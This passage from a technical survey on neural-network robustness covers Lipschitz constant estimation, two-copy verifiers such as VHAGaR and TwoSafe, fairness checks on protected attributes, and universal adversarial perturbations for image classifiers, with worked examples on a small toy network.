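LipSDP's bounds hold over the entire input space, so in their standard form, restricting the domain doesn't tighten them. They also use the Euclidean norm. Converting a bound on the whole input to the max norm multiplies it by the square root of the number of features, a factor of 28 for a 784-pixel image. A bound on one feature needs no conversion, because the two norms are equal when only one feature changes.

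### Exact constants and estimates from samples

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for every network. It is difficult because the gradient depends on which hidden units are active. A network with 100 ReLU units has about 10^30 combinations of active and inactive units, some of which may not occur at any input. According to Zhang and colleagues, even with one hidden layer, finding the largest sum of absolute derivatives is equivalent to Max-Cut, a hard problem about dividing a graph into two parts.

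LipMIP (Jordan and Dimakis, 2020) solves the problem exactly for ReLU networks by mixed-integer programming. It represents each unit's state, active or inactive, as a variable and searches for the input and combination of states that give the largest gradient. Its worst-case running time is exponential. The formulation Luo gives is exact only if the units don't switch at the same point in a degenerate way. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, it would return 2 instead of 1, because it allows both units to have slope 1 at x = 0. Trained weights almost never line up like this.

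Sampling takes much less computation but gives no guarantee, because the largest derivative in a sample is only a lower bound on the true maximum. Luo also describes a method based on extreme value theory that fits a distribution to the largest gradients from many samples and uses it to estimate the maximum. The estimate can still be too low, because no fitted distribution can account for a steep region that all the samples missed. Sampling is most useful alongside a proven upper bound, because a small gap between the two shows that both are close to the true maximum.

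| Method | What it assumes | Cost | Result for f | Why it can be loose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | Slopes of size at most 1 | One matrix norm per layer | 2 for the whole input | Layers rarely align perfectly |
| Absolute weights | Slopes of size at most 1 | One matrix product per layer | 2 for x1, 2 for x2 | Ignores cancellation |
| RecurJac | Slopes that are bounded and never negative; a bounded region | Polynomial in network size | 2 for x1, 1 for x2 | Many units have uncertain slopes on a large domain |
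| LipSDP-Neuron | Slopes within a fixed range, never negative | About 12 minutes for 3,000 hidden units | 2 for x1, 1 for x2 | Ignores the domain and which units can be active together |
| LipMIP | A ReLU network without degenerate switching | Exponential in the worst case | 2 for x1, 1 for x2 | Exact if the solver finishes |

Luo's 2025 review of estimation methods still ends with LipMIP. Transformers pose a further problem because standard self-attention, the operation by which they combine different parts of the input, has no finite Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. Any useful bound for them must therefore be limited to a stated, bounded domain.

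In *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use the spectral norm of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the predicted probabilities change when the input moves in the most sensitive direction. They derive bounds on this norm for common architectures, including transformers, and report that it correlates strongly with vulnerability to attacks on standard image datasets and medical images.

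The metric gives one number for the whole input, so it does not show which feature is responsible. It also saturates along with the probabilities, because for two classes it equals p(1 − p) times the squared length of the margin's gradient. An average would therefore mostly describe inputs near the decision boundary.

### Using a bound to certify decisions

A bound on each feature leads directly to a certificate. Suppose that an input has margin m and that feature i changes by at most e. The score then changes by at most L_i·e. To flip the decision, the score has to reach the threshold, which takes a change of at least m. The decision therefore cannot flip if

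m > L_i·e.

The bound has to hold at every value between the feature's old and new values, and this is guaranteed if the domain is a box. With threshold 1, the input (0.8, 0.2) has a margin of 0.6. The exact constants certify changes of up to 0.3 in x1 and 0.6 in x2, while the absolute-weight bounds certify only 0.3 for each. The exact constant for x2 is still conservative, because changing x2 alone cannot flip this decision.

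If several features change together, the analyst can bound the change in score by adding up the products L_i·e_i. Suppose again that x1 is accurate to within 0.02 and x2 to within 0.1. The exact constants give a bound of 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14, and the absolute-weight bounds give 0.24. If inputs are spread evenly over the square, the exact constants certify the 80% with a margin above 0.14, but the absolute-weight bounds certify only the 67% with a margin above 0.24.

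Adding the products gives a slightly loose bound, because x1 and x2 have their largest effects in different parts of the square. The true maximum for the two errors together is 0.12, and finding it requires bounding the pair as a group. An exact verifier, such as Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's, works on the decision directly instead.

With more than two classes, the bound must apply to differences between scores. The photograph has scores of 4.1 for "cat" and 3.8 for "dog". If raising some feature lowers the cat score and raises the dog score, each at a rate of 1, the difference between them shrinks at a rate of 2, so the correct limit on the change is 0.15. Bounding only the cat score would give a limit of 0.3, which is too large because a change of 0.2 already gives 3.9 for "cat" and 4.0 for "dog".

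If the last weight matrix is replaced with the difference between two of its rows, the network's only output is the difference between the two classes' scores, and any of the methods above can bound this difference. The certificate must hold against every other class. A classifier with ten classes has 45 pairs of classes, so a complete table of model-level bounds needs 45 numbers per feature.

Fazlyab and colleagues instead use a single constant to bound the vector of all the scores, and certify a change of up to the margin divided by √2 times that constant. This is valid, but it counts changes that all the scores share. In the earlier example, the scores f + 3·x2 and 1.5 + 3·x2 have slopes of up to 4 and 3 in x2, so the vector's constant for x2 is 5. Multiplying by √2 gives 7.1, compared with 1 for the difference between the scores, so the certified change in x2 is about seven times smaller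 than it needs to be.

### Partial Lipschitz constants for groups of features

In 2022, engineers at the French aerospace and defence company Thales and their academic partners developed partial Lipschitz constants into a tool for designing networks. They start from a weighted norm. For a network T and a positive definite matrix Ω, the weighted Lipschitz constant is a number θ such that

‖T(x + z) − T(x)‖ ≤ θ·√(zᵀΩ⁻¹z), for every input x and every change z.

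The matrix Ω can be the covariance matrix of the measurement errors. The square root then measures each change relative to the error size the engineers expect, and accounts for any correlation between sensors. If the errors are small, the smallest such θ describes how much they can spread the output at the most sensitive input. A bound on θ can be computed by putting an extra linear layer, Ω^½, in front of the network and applying an ordinary estimator, such as LipSDP-Neuron, which the Thales team used.

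To isolate one feature or a group of features, they keep its scale at 1 and multiply the scale of all other features by ε, which is between 0 and 1. At ε = 1, the result is the Lipschitz constant for the whole input. As ε approaches 0, the other features become fixed and the result approaches the partial Lipschitz constant for the isolated feature or group. For f, the exact value for x1 is 2 at every ε, while the exact value for x2 falls from 2 at ε = 1 to 1.12 at ε = 0.5 and 1 at ε = 0.

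The team plots these values on a radar chart that they call a Lipschitz star. Each feature has its own branch, and each value of ε has its own line. The line for ε = 1 is a circle, because it shows the same overall constant on every branch. If a branch stays long as ε shrinks, its feature can cause a large change in the output on its own.

They first tested the method on a quadratic polynomial with three features, each between −50 and 50, for which they could calculate the true constants. They varied one of the polynomial's coefficients, γ. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 30 ReLU units on data from the polynomial, both in the standard way and with spectral normalisation, which limits the spectral norm of every layer during training so that the product of the norms stays below a target.

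| Model | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values, γ = 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 141.4 |
| Standard network | 133.9 | 211.7 | 299.7 | 315.3 |
| Spectrally normalised network | 6.75 | 76.3 | 136.0 | 141.2 |
| True values, γ = 1 | 51 | 100 | 150 | 187.4 |
| Standard network | 274.7 | 298.9 | 388.7 | 400.5 |
| Spectrally normalised network | 59.5 | 80.3 | 183.7 | 189.0 |

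Standard training gave feature 1 a bound 134 times its true value at γ = 0. The team concludes that the network is much more sensitive than the function it learned, and therefore vulnerable to attack, but this comparison does not establish that, because the true values are maxima within the cube and the network's values are upper bounds over all of space. The difference could come from the network's behaviour inside the cube or far outside the data, or from looseness in LipSDP. Computing the largest gradient over many points in the cube would have helped to separate these explanations.

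Spectral normalisation brought the overall constant close to the true one, but only because the team chose the target to achieve this. The constants of the individual features are better evidence, and all of them moved much closer to their true values. For feature 2, however, the bound at γ = 0 is 76.3, below the true value of 100, so the network cannot reproduce the polynomial's steepest response to that feature. The normalised mean squared error rose from 0.007 to 0.011 at γ = 0 and from 0.006 to 0.014 at γ = 1, but is still small.

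One of the true values printed in the study's table must be wrong. The table gives 122.5 for features 2 and 3 together at γ = 0. If that were correct, the constant for all three features could be no larger than about 122.5, since feature 1 contributes at most 1, yet the table gives 141.4. The value for the pair should also be about 141.4.

The main application was a network that refines the estimated flying time of an aircraft between take-off and landing. It had 14 inputs and ten hidden layers of 30 units, and was trained on about 2.2 million flights. Flight distance and the initial estimate had the largest partial constants, followed by the longitudes of the departure and destination airports. The constant for the initial estimate was close to that of the whole input, which is unsurprising because the network's task is to correct that estimate.

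The team suggests that distance matters because air traffic rules prevent pilots from speeding up on longer routes, and that the longitudes reflect differences in air traffic equipment between countries. Both explanations are plausible, but the team tested neither. All of their tasks were regression, so there was no decision to certify. For a regression model, multiplying the bound by the largest error in a feature gives the most that this error can change the prediction.

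The team also bounded pairs of features. The bound for a pair is never smaller than the bound for either member, so one sensitive feature makes every pair containing it look important. They therefore rescaled the pair bounds to show how much the second feature adds. In a network that predicts a power plant's output, exhaust vacuum had the largest constant of the four features, but the rescaled bounds for its pairs were only 0.04 to 0.06. Two less sensitive features had a rescaled bound of 0.57 as a pair, so testing them separately would understate their joint effect.

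Categorical features are a weak point of the study. The team notes that a small change to an unordered category may be meaningless, but still reports a coupling between an aircraft's speed and its airline. In a network that predicts the fuel consumption of cars, the car's origin, also a category, was one of the two most sensitive features.

On the four practical datasets, the team compared spectral normalisation with adversarial training, which adds inputs with worst-case perturbations to the training data. For the flight-time network, they perturbed only the five most sensitive features, and found that perturbing all the features worked no better. Adversarial training shrank the Lipschitz stars and slightly improved accuracy, but spectral normalisation was more effective overall at reducing the Lipschitz constants. The comparison is biased towards spectral normalisation because that method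 directly limits the weights from which LipSDP computes its bound. Attacking both kinds of trained network and measuring the resulting errors would have been a fairer test.

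## Verifying that changing a feature never changes a confident decision

A partial Lipschitz constant certifies decisions indirectly, by applying a feature's steepest slope to every input in the domain. A verifier can instead try to prove directly that no allowed change to the feature alters the class of any input whose margin is above a given level. The lowest level at which this holds is a worst-case measure of sensitivity to the feature. A higher value means that changing the feature can overturn more confident decisions.

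### Two copies of the network

Comparing two inputs, x and x′, takes two runs of the network. The verifier therefore writes out the network's computation twice, with separate variables for each input, and gives a solver four conditions to satisfy at once:

1. Both x and x′ lie in the input domain.
2. No feature differs between x and x′ by more than its tolerance.
3. The margin at x is above m.
4. The two copies predict different classes.

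If the solver finds values that satisfy all four, they form a counterexample. If it proves that no such values exist, every decision with a margin above m is safe, including decisions on untested inputs.

If the tolerance is zero for every feature but one, the margin above which decisions are safe measures the network's sensitivity to that feature. In the small network f on the unit square, class 1 means a score above 1.5, and the feature can shift by up to 0.1. Lowering x1 from 0.85 to 0.75 at x2 = 0.2 reduces the score from 1.7 to 1.5, which overturns a decision with a margin of 0.2. The score changes by at most 2 × 0.1, so no decision with a larger margin can be overturned. For x2, one of the worst pairs is (0.7, 0.9) and (0.7, 0.8), with scores of 1.6 and 1.5. Decisions are therefore safe above a margin of 0.2 for changes in x1 and 0.1 for changes in x2.

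The partial Lipschitz constants give the same two numbers here, because the slope with respect to each feature is steepest somewhere along the decision boundary. With a threshold of 1.95, the boundary lies close to the top right corner, where x2 can change only slightly before it reaches the edge of the square or drops below x1. The exact safe margin for x2 is then 0.05, while the Lipschitz certificate still requires 0.1.

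In 2024, Athavale and colleagues built a two-copy verifier on top of Marabou, a tool that checks properties of a single network. Marabou can't handle softmax, so they approximated softmax with a piecewise linear function. They used binary search to find the lowest confidence at which a network is robust. Their test networks had at most 15 ReLU units.

### Exempting uncertain inputs

Inputs near the decision boundary need some exemption, and researchers have proposed several kinds.

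Leino and colleagues build the exemption into the classifier by adding an abstain class. The classifier abstains whenever the margin is too small for its Lipschitz constant to rule out a change of class. For a shift of 0.1 in x1, f would abstain at margins up to 0.2, which occur on 25% of the unit square. The user can see when the classifier abstains, and the method needs no solver. However, a loose constant causes needless abstentions. For the same shift in x2, f would abstain on 12.5% of the square with the exact constant of 1, but on 25% with the absolute-weight bound of 2.

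Confidence-based global robustness leaves the classifier unchanged but exempts some inputs from the requirement. In the asymmetric version from 2024, a pair fails if the classes differ and the first input is confident. For f, this version gives safe margins of 0.2 for x1 and 0.1 for x2. In the symmetric version, which Athavale and colleagues introduced in 2026, a pair fails only if the classes differ and both inputs are confident. A failure then requires the two scores to lie well away from the threshold on opposite sides, so the safe margins halve to 0.1 and 0.05. As in the earlier example of the dog and the cat, the symmetric version is suitable only if the system doesn't act on uncertain answers.

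Probabilistic versions of this property allow a small share of failures. If x1 moves by a random amount of up to 0.1, the decision of f changes 5% of the time. f would therefore meet a requirement of at most 6%, even though a deliberately chosen shift can change the decision for 20% of inputs. These versions are better suited to random sensor noise than to an adversary.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define confidence as the margin between scores, while Athavale and colleagues use the softmax probability. With two classes, a probability τ corresponds to a margin of ln(τ/(1 − τ)), which is 0.41 at τ = 0.6, 2.2 at 0.9 and 4.6 at 0.99.

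Neither number can be compared between networks without a common scale. Suppose a two-class model has the margin f − 1.5. Changing x1 never changes a decision made with confidence above 0.55, and for x2 the threshold is 0.52. Multiplying the margin by 10 changes no decisions but raises these thresholds to 0.88 and 0.73. Rescaling preserves the ranking of the features but not comparisons with other networks.

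### The smallest safe margin

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen call the lowest safe margin the minimal globally robust bound, and their verifier VHAGaR computes it for image classifiers. Standard solvers can't directly handle a condition that must hold for every input, so VHAGaR instead finds the largest margin at which some allowed change still alters the class. The two margins differ only by the smallest step in the computer's arithmetic.

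Like LipMIP, VHAGaR uses mixed-integer programming, with a variable for the state of each ReLU unit. Two copies need twice as many of these variables, which squares the number of possible combinations. VHAGaR reduces the search in two ways:

- It adds relations between the copies. Lowering x1 in f, for example, can't raise the output of either hidden unit, so a unit that is inactive before the change must be inactive after it. If only a few pixels change, many units in a convolutional network receive identical inputs in both copies, and one variable can serve for both.
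- It attacks the network first. Starting from 10,000 inputs with a wide range of margins, it adjusts both the inputs and the perturbations by gradient steps to find flips at high margins. The best flip gives the solver a lower bound and a good place to start.

The solver keeps a lower bound from the worst flip found so far and an upper bound from what it has proved, and the user can stop it at any time. On a convolutional network with 540 neurons, the plain encoding left a large gap between the bounds after ten minutes, while the full method closed the gap in 72 seconds.

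A perturbation in these experiments can change a square of pixels, which is a group of features, or a single quantity such as brightness. The table gives averages over pairs of original and target classes, as percentages of the largest margin the network can produce. A range means the two bounds had not met. Each square labelled "centre" has its top left corner at the middle of the image.

| Network | Change | Smallest safe margin | Highest margin in the dataset | Minutes |
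|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 neurons | Blacken 9×9 pixels, centre | 72% | 73% | 0.8 |
| MNIST, 100 neurons | Blacken 9×9 pixels, corner | 4% | 73% | 99 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Blacken 9×9 pixels, centre | 36% | 30% | 1.2 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Brighten by up to 0.1 | 15–22% | 30% | 180 |
| MNIST, 550 neurons | Rotate by 10 degrees | 80–81% | 30% | 1.6 |
| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Blacken 5×5 pixels, centre | 18–19% | 42% | 2.4 |
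| MNIST, 2,077 neurons | Blacken 5×5 pixels, corner | 2% | 42% | 1.8 |
| CIFAR-10, 664 neurons | Blacken 5×5 pixels, corner | 15–18% | 43% | 26 |

As expected for digits, the centre of the image matters far more than the corner. The corner matters more on CIFAR-10, possibly because the photographs have no blank border. In a finer test, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen divided the digit images into squares of 4 by 4 pixels and let each square change arbitrarily. For the digit 0, the classifier was most vulnerable to changes at the centre, but some changes to the background could also alter the class.

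The margin needed also depends on the target class. A 5×5 occlusion at the centre cannot change an image's classification from 5 to 4 if the margin is above 2, but a change from 5 to 0 is ruled out only above a margin of 13. A single sensitivity figure for the digit 5 would not show this difference.

The third and fourth columns show that, for central occlusion and for rotation, the safe margin of the 550-neuron network is on average higher than the highest margin of any image in the dataset, so the guarantee covers few if any real digits. But decisions on real digits aren't necessarily easy to overturn. Among 70,000 dataset images, the highest margin at which central occlusion overturned a decision was 9% of the maximum, compared with 36% over the full box.

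Within three hours, VHAGaR's two bounds were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for Marabou, which Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen had extended with a binary search. The second figure exaggerates the difference, because Marabou's upper bounds exceeded the largest possible margin in every test they report and so ruled out no possible value. Marabou's lower bounds, often below 10% of that margin on the convolutional networks, are better evidence that it performed poorly.

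### Tracking the difference between the copies

In 2026, Athavale and colleagues presented TwoSafe, a tool that approximates the possible outputs with a set containing all of them, instead of encoding the ReLU units exactly. The set is a zonotope, which consists of the points reached from a centre by adding fixed vectors, called generators, each scaled by any factor between −1 and 1. TwoSafe carries three zonotopes through the network, one for each copy and one for the difference between the copies.

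Here is the calculation for x2 in the small network, with a shift of up to 0.1 and x1 held fixed.

**Encode the pairs.** Both copies share the value x1 = 0.5 + 0.5p, where p is between −1 and 1. For x2, they share most of the movement but each has a small part of its own:

x2 = 0.5 + 0.45q + 0.05s and x2′ = 0.5 + 0.45q + 0.05s′.

Both values stay between 0 and 1, and their difference d = 0.05s − 0.05s′ stays between −0.1 and 0.1. Athavale and colleagues call this a differential halo zonotope because the separate terms form a small halo around each shared point. They prove that the zonotope contains exactly the allowed pairs. If the copies shared every term, the verifier would only compare each input with itself.

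Applying the weights involves no approximation. The input to the first hidden unit is x1 + x2, so it differs between the copies by d. The input to the second is x1 − x2, so it differs by −d.

After the ReLUs, the first unit's output difference is still d because that unit is always active. The second unit may be active in one copy and inactive in the other, so its output difference lies between 0 and −d. The zonotope encloses this range as −0.5d + 0.05t, where t is a new generator for the approximation error.

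Adding up the outputs gives a score difference of d − 0.5d + 0.05t = 0.5d + 0.05t, which lies between −0.1 and 0.1. This matches the safe margin of 0.1 found earlier. For x1, the same calculation gives 1.5d + 0.05t, which is at most 0.2.

Without the third zonotope, the bound on the score difference would be 0.55 instead of 0.1. Each copy would have its own error term of up to 0.25 for the second unit, and these errors wouldn't cancel when the verifier subtracts one copy's score from the other's.

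For each ordered pair of different classes, TwoSafe uses a linear-programming solver to check whether the first copy can predict one class confidently while the second predicts the other. In the symmetric version, the second prediction must also be confident. A network with five classes needs up to 20 such checks. If none has a solution, the region is safe. If one does, TwoSafe runs the candidate pair of inputs through the real network to check whether it is a true counterexample.

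If the result is inconclusive, TwoSafe halves a generator and analyses each half separately, repeating as needed. Halving the shared generator for x1 gives overlapping ranges, 0 to 0.55 and 0.45 to 1, so every pair stays together in at least one half. Halving the input range instead would separate the inputs of many failing pairs, because with a threshold of 1 much of the boundary of f lies at the cut, x1 = 0.5. The verifier would then never compare those inputs.

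The confidence check is also approximate. Softmax confidence above τ implies that the top score leads every other score by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)), and TwoSafe checks this simpler condition instead. With five classes and τ = 0.9, an input whose top score leads each of the other four by 2.2 meets the condition, although its confidence is only 0.69. TwoSafe therefore has to prove the property for more inputs than the user requested, which is safe but can make a proof fail. The 2024 tool's approximation was much coarser, with an error of up to 0.40 for five classes.

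Athavale and colleagues checked the core results behind the method in Isabelle, a proof assistant. Their code depends on a commercial floating-point solver, which those proofs don't cover.

### What the 2026 verifier proved

The largest of the four test networks had 500 ReLU units and 561 inputs. The table covers three of the networks, with a time limit of two hours. Times are for successful proofs unless otherwise noted. Inputs are in normalised units, and all features could change by the stated amount at once.

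| Network | Change | Confidence | Asymmetric | Symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classifier (16 inputs, 80 units) | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | 58 s |
| Particle classifier | 0.001 | 0.99 | 2 s | 5 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (5 inputs, 300 units) | 0.001 | 0.6 | Timeout | 6,914 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.001 | 0.7 | 6,742 s | 6,355 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 0.001 | 0.99 | 182 s | 146 s |
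| Activity recognition (561 inputs, 500 units) | 0.001 | 0.6 | 1.4 s | 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.6 | Out of memory | Counterexample, 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.5 s | 7 s |

Proofs are generally faster at higher confidence because fewer inputs have to be safe. Network size is a poor guide to difficulty. TwoSafe verified the activity network without splitting a single generator, whereas the smaller aircraft network needed 168,798 splits for the symmetric proof at 0.6. The activity network was trained with a penalty on large weights (L1 regularisation), which tends to make verification easier, so verification may not scale from 15 units to 500 on ordinary networks.

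A timeout can mean that the property is false or that it is true but hard to prove. TwoSafe has no dedicated search for counterexamples, so it often can't distinguish the two cases. Any pair that violates the symmetric property also violates the asymmetric one, so the counterexample for the activity network at a confidence of 0.6 disproves both, although Athavale and colleagues list the asymmetric result as inconclusive.

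These experiments measure the robustness of whole networks, so they don't rank features. The algorithm accepts a separate tolerance for each feature, so a user could rank features by running the analysis once for each one, with all other tolerances set to zero. For the activity network, that would mean 561 runs at each confidence level, which is feasible if each run takes a few seconds.

### Guarantees that cover no inputs

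A confidence-based guarantee can hold without covering any decisions, as it did for some tolerances on the Adult census data. In the earlier two-class model with margin f − 1.5, the score never exceeds 2, so confidence in class 1 never exceeds 0.62. Confidence in class 0 never exceeds 0.82. The model therefore satisfies global robustness at a confidence of 0.9 for any tolerance, but only because none of its decisions are that confident. At a confidence of 0.7, the guarantee covers 16% of the square, all of it in class 0.

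This may have happened in the aircraft experiments. Athavale and colleagues looked for confident inputs by testing the centres of the zonotopes, and found some for every network except this one. The 182-second and 6,742-second proofs may therefore be vacuous, although a few test points can easily miss a confident region. The domain was also small for a global guarantee, because three of the five inputs could vary by less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

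Checking whether a guarantee is empty, meaning that no input reaches the stated confidence, is simpler than proving robustness because it requires only one copy of the network. The solver maximises the confidence over the domain, and the user compares the result with the stated level. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen compute the largest possible margin for each class this way. They also compare it with the highest margin in a dataset, which is worth copying because a guarantee that covers only noise images is almost as useless as an empty one. The share of real inputs above the stated confidence would be even more informative.

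### Splitting cases by the sign of the difference

Most verifiers handle an inconclusive result by dividing the problem into cases, a strategy called branch and bound. They usually pick a ReLU unit and treat its active and inactive states separately. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* proposes a method for two-copy problems, SABRE, which instead picks a hidden unit and separates the pairs in which the unit's input is larger in the first copy from those in which it is larger in the second.

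The small network shows why this can help. The enclosure −0.5d + 0.05t for the second hidden unit allows its output to differ by up to 0.05 even when d = 0 and the copies are identical. Once the sign of d is known, the lines 0 and −d enclose the possible differences exactly. The final bound for f was already exact, but in a deep network errors like this one accumulate from layer to layer.

SABRE bounds the change in one output but doesn't check whether the class changes. The experiments covered 817 problems on aircraft, digit, object and traffic-sign networks. Every method started with RaVeN, an approximate verifier that doesn't split cases. RaVeN solved 115 of the problems, and the table shows how many more each kind of splitting solved.

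| Networks | Problems | Split by sign of difference (SABRE) | Split by state of one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 230 | 67 | 9–12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 156 | 54 | 23–27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 156 | 27 | 6–8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 158 | 23 | 28–31 |
| Traffic signs | 117 | 33 | 23–24 |

SABRE and RaVeN together solved 39% of the problems within the time limits. On CIFAR-10, ordinary splitting did better overall. It solved 16 problems to SABRE's 5 when inputs could differ by 1/256, but only 4 to SABRE's 8 when they could differ by 3/256. Separating positive from negative differences gains little when the differences are tiny.

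The image results are also much less global than the property's name suggests. Each domain was a small box around one image, in which a pixel could vary by at most 12/256 in either direction, so a proof covers all pairs of inputs in that box but no other photograph.

One experiment directly relevant to measuring single features varied the fraction of inputs that could change, choosing those inputs at random, with 45 problems at each setting. SABRE solved 24 when all inputs could change, 35 when half could and 41 when an eighth could. For ordinary splitting, the number rose from 15–17 to 39–40. When fewer inputs could change, fewer ReLU units also had an uncertain state. Proving that one feature is harmless should therefore usually be easier than proving the whole network robust, although an analyst has to repeat the proof for every feature.

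### Protected attributes

To test whether decisions depend on a protected attribute such as gender or race, a verifier gives the two copies of the network different values of the attribute and looks for a pair of inputs that receive different classes. Athavale and colleagues define a classifier as globally fair if it assigns the same class to (s, n) and (s′, n′) whenever s and s′ differ and n and n′ are within a tolerance ε of each other, where s is the sensitive attribute and n stands for all the other features.

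If ε = 0, any network whose output does not depend on the attribute satisfies the requirement without an exemption. The boundary problem returns when ε is above zero, because switching the attribute and then switching it back can change the other features slightly. Athavale and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the requirement only to confident decisions.

Suppose the yes-or-no answer x2 from the earlier example is a protected attribute, and an application succeeds if its score is above 1.5. An applicant with attribute 0 scores 2·x1, and one with attribute 1 scores x1 + 1. The attribute determines the outcome for every applicant with x1 between 0.5 and 0.75.

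| x1 | Score, attribute 0 | Score, attribute 1 | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.55 | Rejected with margin 0.40; accepted with margin 0.05 |
| 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.65 | Rejected with margin 0.20; accepted with margin 0.15 |
| 0.74 | 1.48 | 1.74 | Rejected with margin 0.02; accepted with margin 0.24 |

Under the asymmetric definition, the network is fair only for margins of 0.5 or more, because some clear rejections depend on the attribute. Under the symmetric definition, it is fair for margins above 0.17, because no applicant gets opposite outcomes that both have margins above that level. A regulator should be wary of the symmetric definition here, because the network would pass at a required margin of 0.2 even though it rejects the first applicant by a wide margin and would accept the same person with the other attribute. Sending uncertain acceptances to a human reviewer wouldn't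 help this applicant, because the rejection was confident.

Even a proof of fairness with no exemptions covers only the direct effect of the attribute. If a classifier doesn't use race but relies on a postcode strongly associated with it, changing race alone never changes the decision. The analyst can test the postcode as a separate feature, but the verifier can't determine whether its influence is acceptable.

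### Counting sensitive regions

A single counterexample shows that a feature can change a decision, but not how often it does. In the example above, the attribute decides the outcome for a quarter of applicants if x1 is uniformly distributed. A yes-or-no verifier would return the same result if the attribute decided the outcome for only one applicant in a million.

Tree ensembles, such as random forests, allow an exact count of the failures. Each tree compares features with fixed thresholds, and the ensemble combines the trees' outputs. The thresholds together divide the input domain into a finite number of boxes, and the class is constant within each box. A box is sensitive to a feature if changing only that feature can lead to a box with a different class.

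Suppose three trees vote on points in the unit square. The first votes "yes" if x1 > 0.5, the second if x1 > 0.75 and the third if x2 > 0.75, and two votes are enough. The thresholds produce six boxes:

| | x1 up to 0.5 | x1 from 0.5 to 0.75 | x1 above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 above 0.75 | 1 vote: no | 2 votes: yes | 3 votes: yes |
| x2 up to 0.75 | 0 votes: no | 1 vote: no | 2 votes: yes |

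Both rows contain both classes, so all six boxes are sensitive to x1. Only the two boxes in the middle column are sensitive to x2. A yes-or-no check would find sensitivity to both features, but counting the sensitive boxes distinguishes them.

To turn a count of boxes into a probability, the analyst has to weight each box by its volume or by the share of data inside it, because the boxes differ in size. The two boxes that are sensitive to x2 are a third of the total but cover only a quarter of the square, and they might contain very few real inputs. The number of boxes is a harder problem. With 20 features and ten thresholds for each, there are 11^20 boxes, or about 7 × 10^20. An exact count is then practical only if an algorithm can treat large groups of boxes together. Otherwise, the analyst has to estimate the count by sampling.

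Counting is less suited to a ReLU network. The network also divides its domain into a finite number of pieces, but the score varies within each piece and the decision boundary can cut through it, as it does in both pieces of f. The analyst then has to measure the volume of the sensitive part of each piece, which becomes very difficult with many features. FairQuant, a fairness verifier that Athavale and colleagues contrast with their own, divides the input space into parts, tries to prove each part fair, and reports the proportion it could certify, which is a lower bound on the fair proportion. For the applicants above, the result could approach but not exceed 75%, and a low result could come from either an unfair network or a weak proof.

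## Measuring sensitivity of image classifiers to directions and frequencies

Ranking features by sensitivity is a useful way to summarise a classifier with a dozen inputs, but it is much less informative for photographs, where the features are pixels. Objects appear in different places in different photographs, so averaging over many of them spreads the sensitivity across the whole frame, as it did for handwritten digits and moving shapes. Neighbouring pixels also vary together. A shadow or camera shake changes thousands of pixels at once, while a single pixel rarely changes on its own unless the sensor is faulty.

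The main problem for robustness is that an attack can spread over many pixels. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1. All the pixels rank equally, and changing one of them by 0.1 moves the score by only 0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.1 in the direction that raises the score moves it by 7.84, whereas choosing the directions at random typically moves it by 0.28. The pattern of increases and decreases across the image therefore matters far more than any single pixel, and a ranking of pixels doesn't show that pattern.

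Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks*, compared the effects of changing one pixel and adding a regular wave pattern to the small colour images in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding the full brightness range to one pixel altered almost none of the predictions. A wave that changed each pixel value by at most 10 of the 255 brightness levels altered between 72% and 96% of the predictions of two convolutional networks. The two changes have similar Euclidean lengths (about 1.5 for the wave and at most 1.7 for the pixel, with brightness between 0 and 1), so size does not explain the wave's greater effect.

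Pixel rankings are still useful if the images are aligned, as brain scans are, or if the expected disturbance is local, such as a sticker. Otherwise, measuring sensitivity to whole patterns can give a better summary.

### Universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define a universal perturbation as a single change v, added to every image, that meets two conditions:

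‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P(class(x + v) ≠ class(x)) ≥ 1 − δ.

The first condition limits the size of v. The probability in the second condition is the fooling rate, the share of images whose predicted class changes. The fooling rate also counts changes from a wrong class to the right one, so it differs from the loss of accuracy.

The fooling rate also differs from the flip share, which allows each input its own shift. In the small network f with threshold 1.5, shifts of up to 0.1 in x1 can flip 20% of inputs, but some of these need a higher x1 and others a lower one. Lowering x1 by 0.1 for every input flips 10%, and lowering both features by 0.1 flips 12%.

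To find such a change for an image classifier, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues went through 10,000 training images one at a time. Whenever the current v failed to fool the network on an image, they computed the smallest addition that would, added it to v and shrank the result back to the permitted size. They repeated this until the fooling rate reached a target. The resulting changes were barely visible, altering no pixel value by more than 10 of 255 levels. The fooling rate on 50,000 new ImageNet photographs ranged from 77.8% for the network VGG-19 to 93.7% for VGG-F. The change computed for VGG-19 also fooled each of five other networks on more than 53% of images.

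These six networks are now a decade old, but the experiment showed that a classifier can have weaknesses that don't depend on the image. A single perturbation doesn't capture all of them, since processing the images in different orders produced perturbations that were almost perpendicular to one another. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on perturbed images, a newly computed perturbation still fooled it on 76.2% of images.

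### Why one direction affects many images

The shortest change that flips an image's class is perpendicular to the nearby decision boundary. For f with threshold 1.5, the perpendicular direction is (1, 0) along the vertical part of the boundary and (0.71, 0.71) along the diagonal part. These directions are only 45 degrees apart, so the same shift can move images across both parts.

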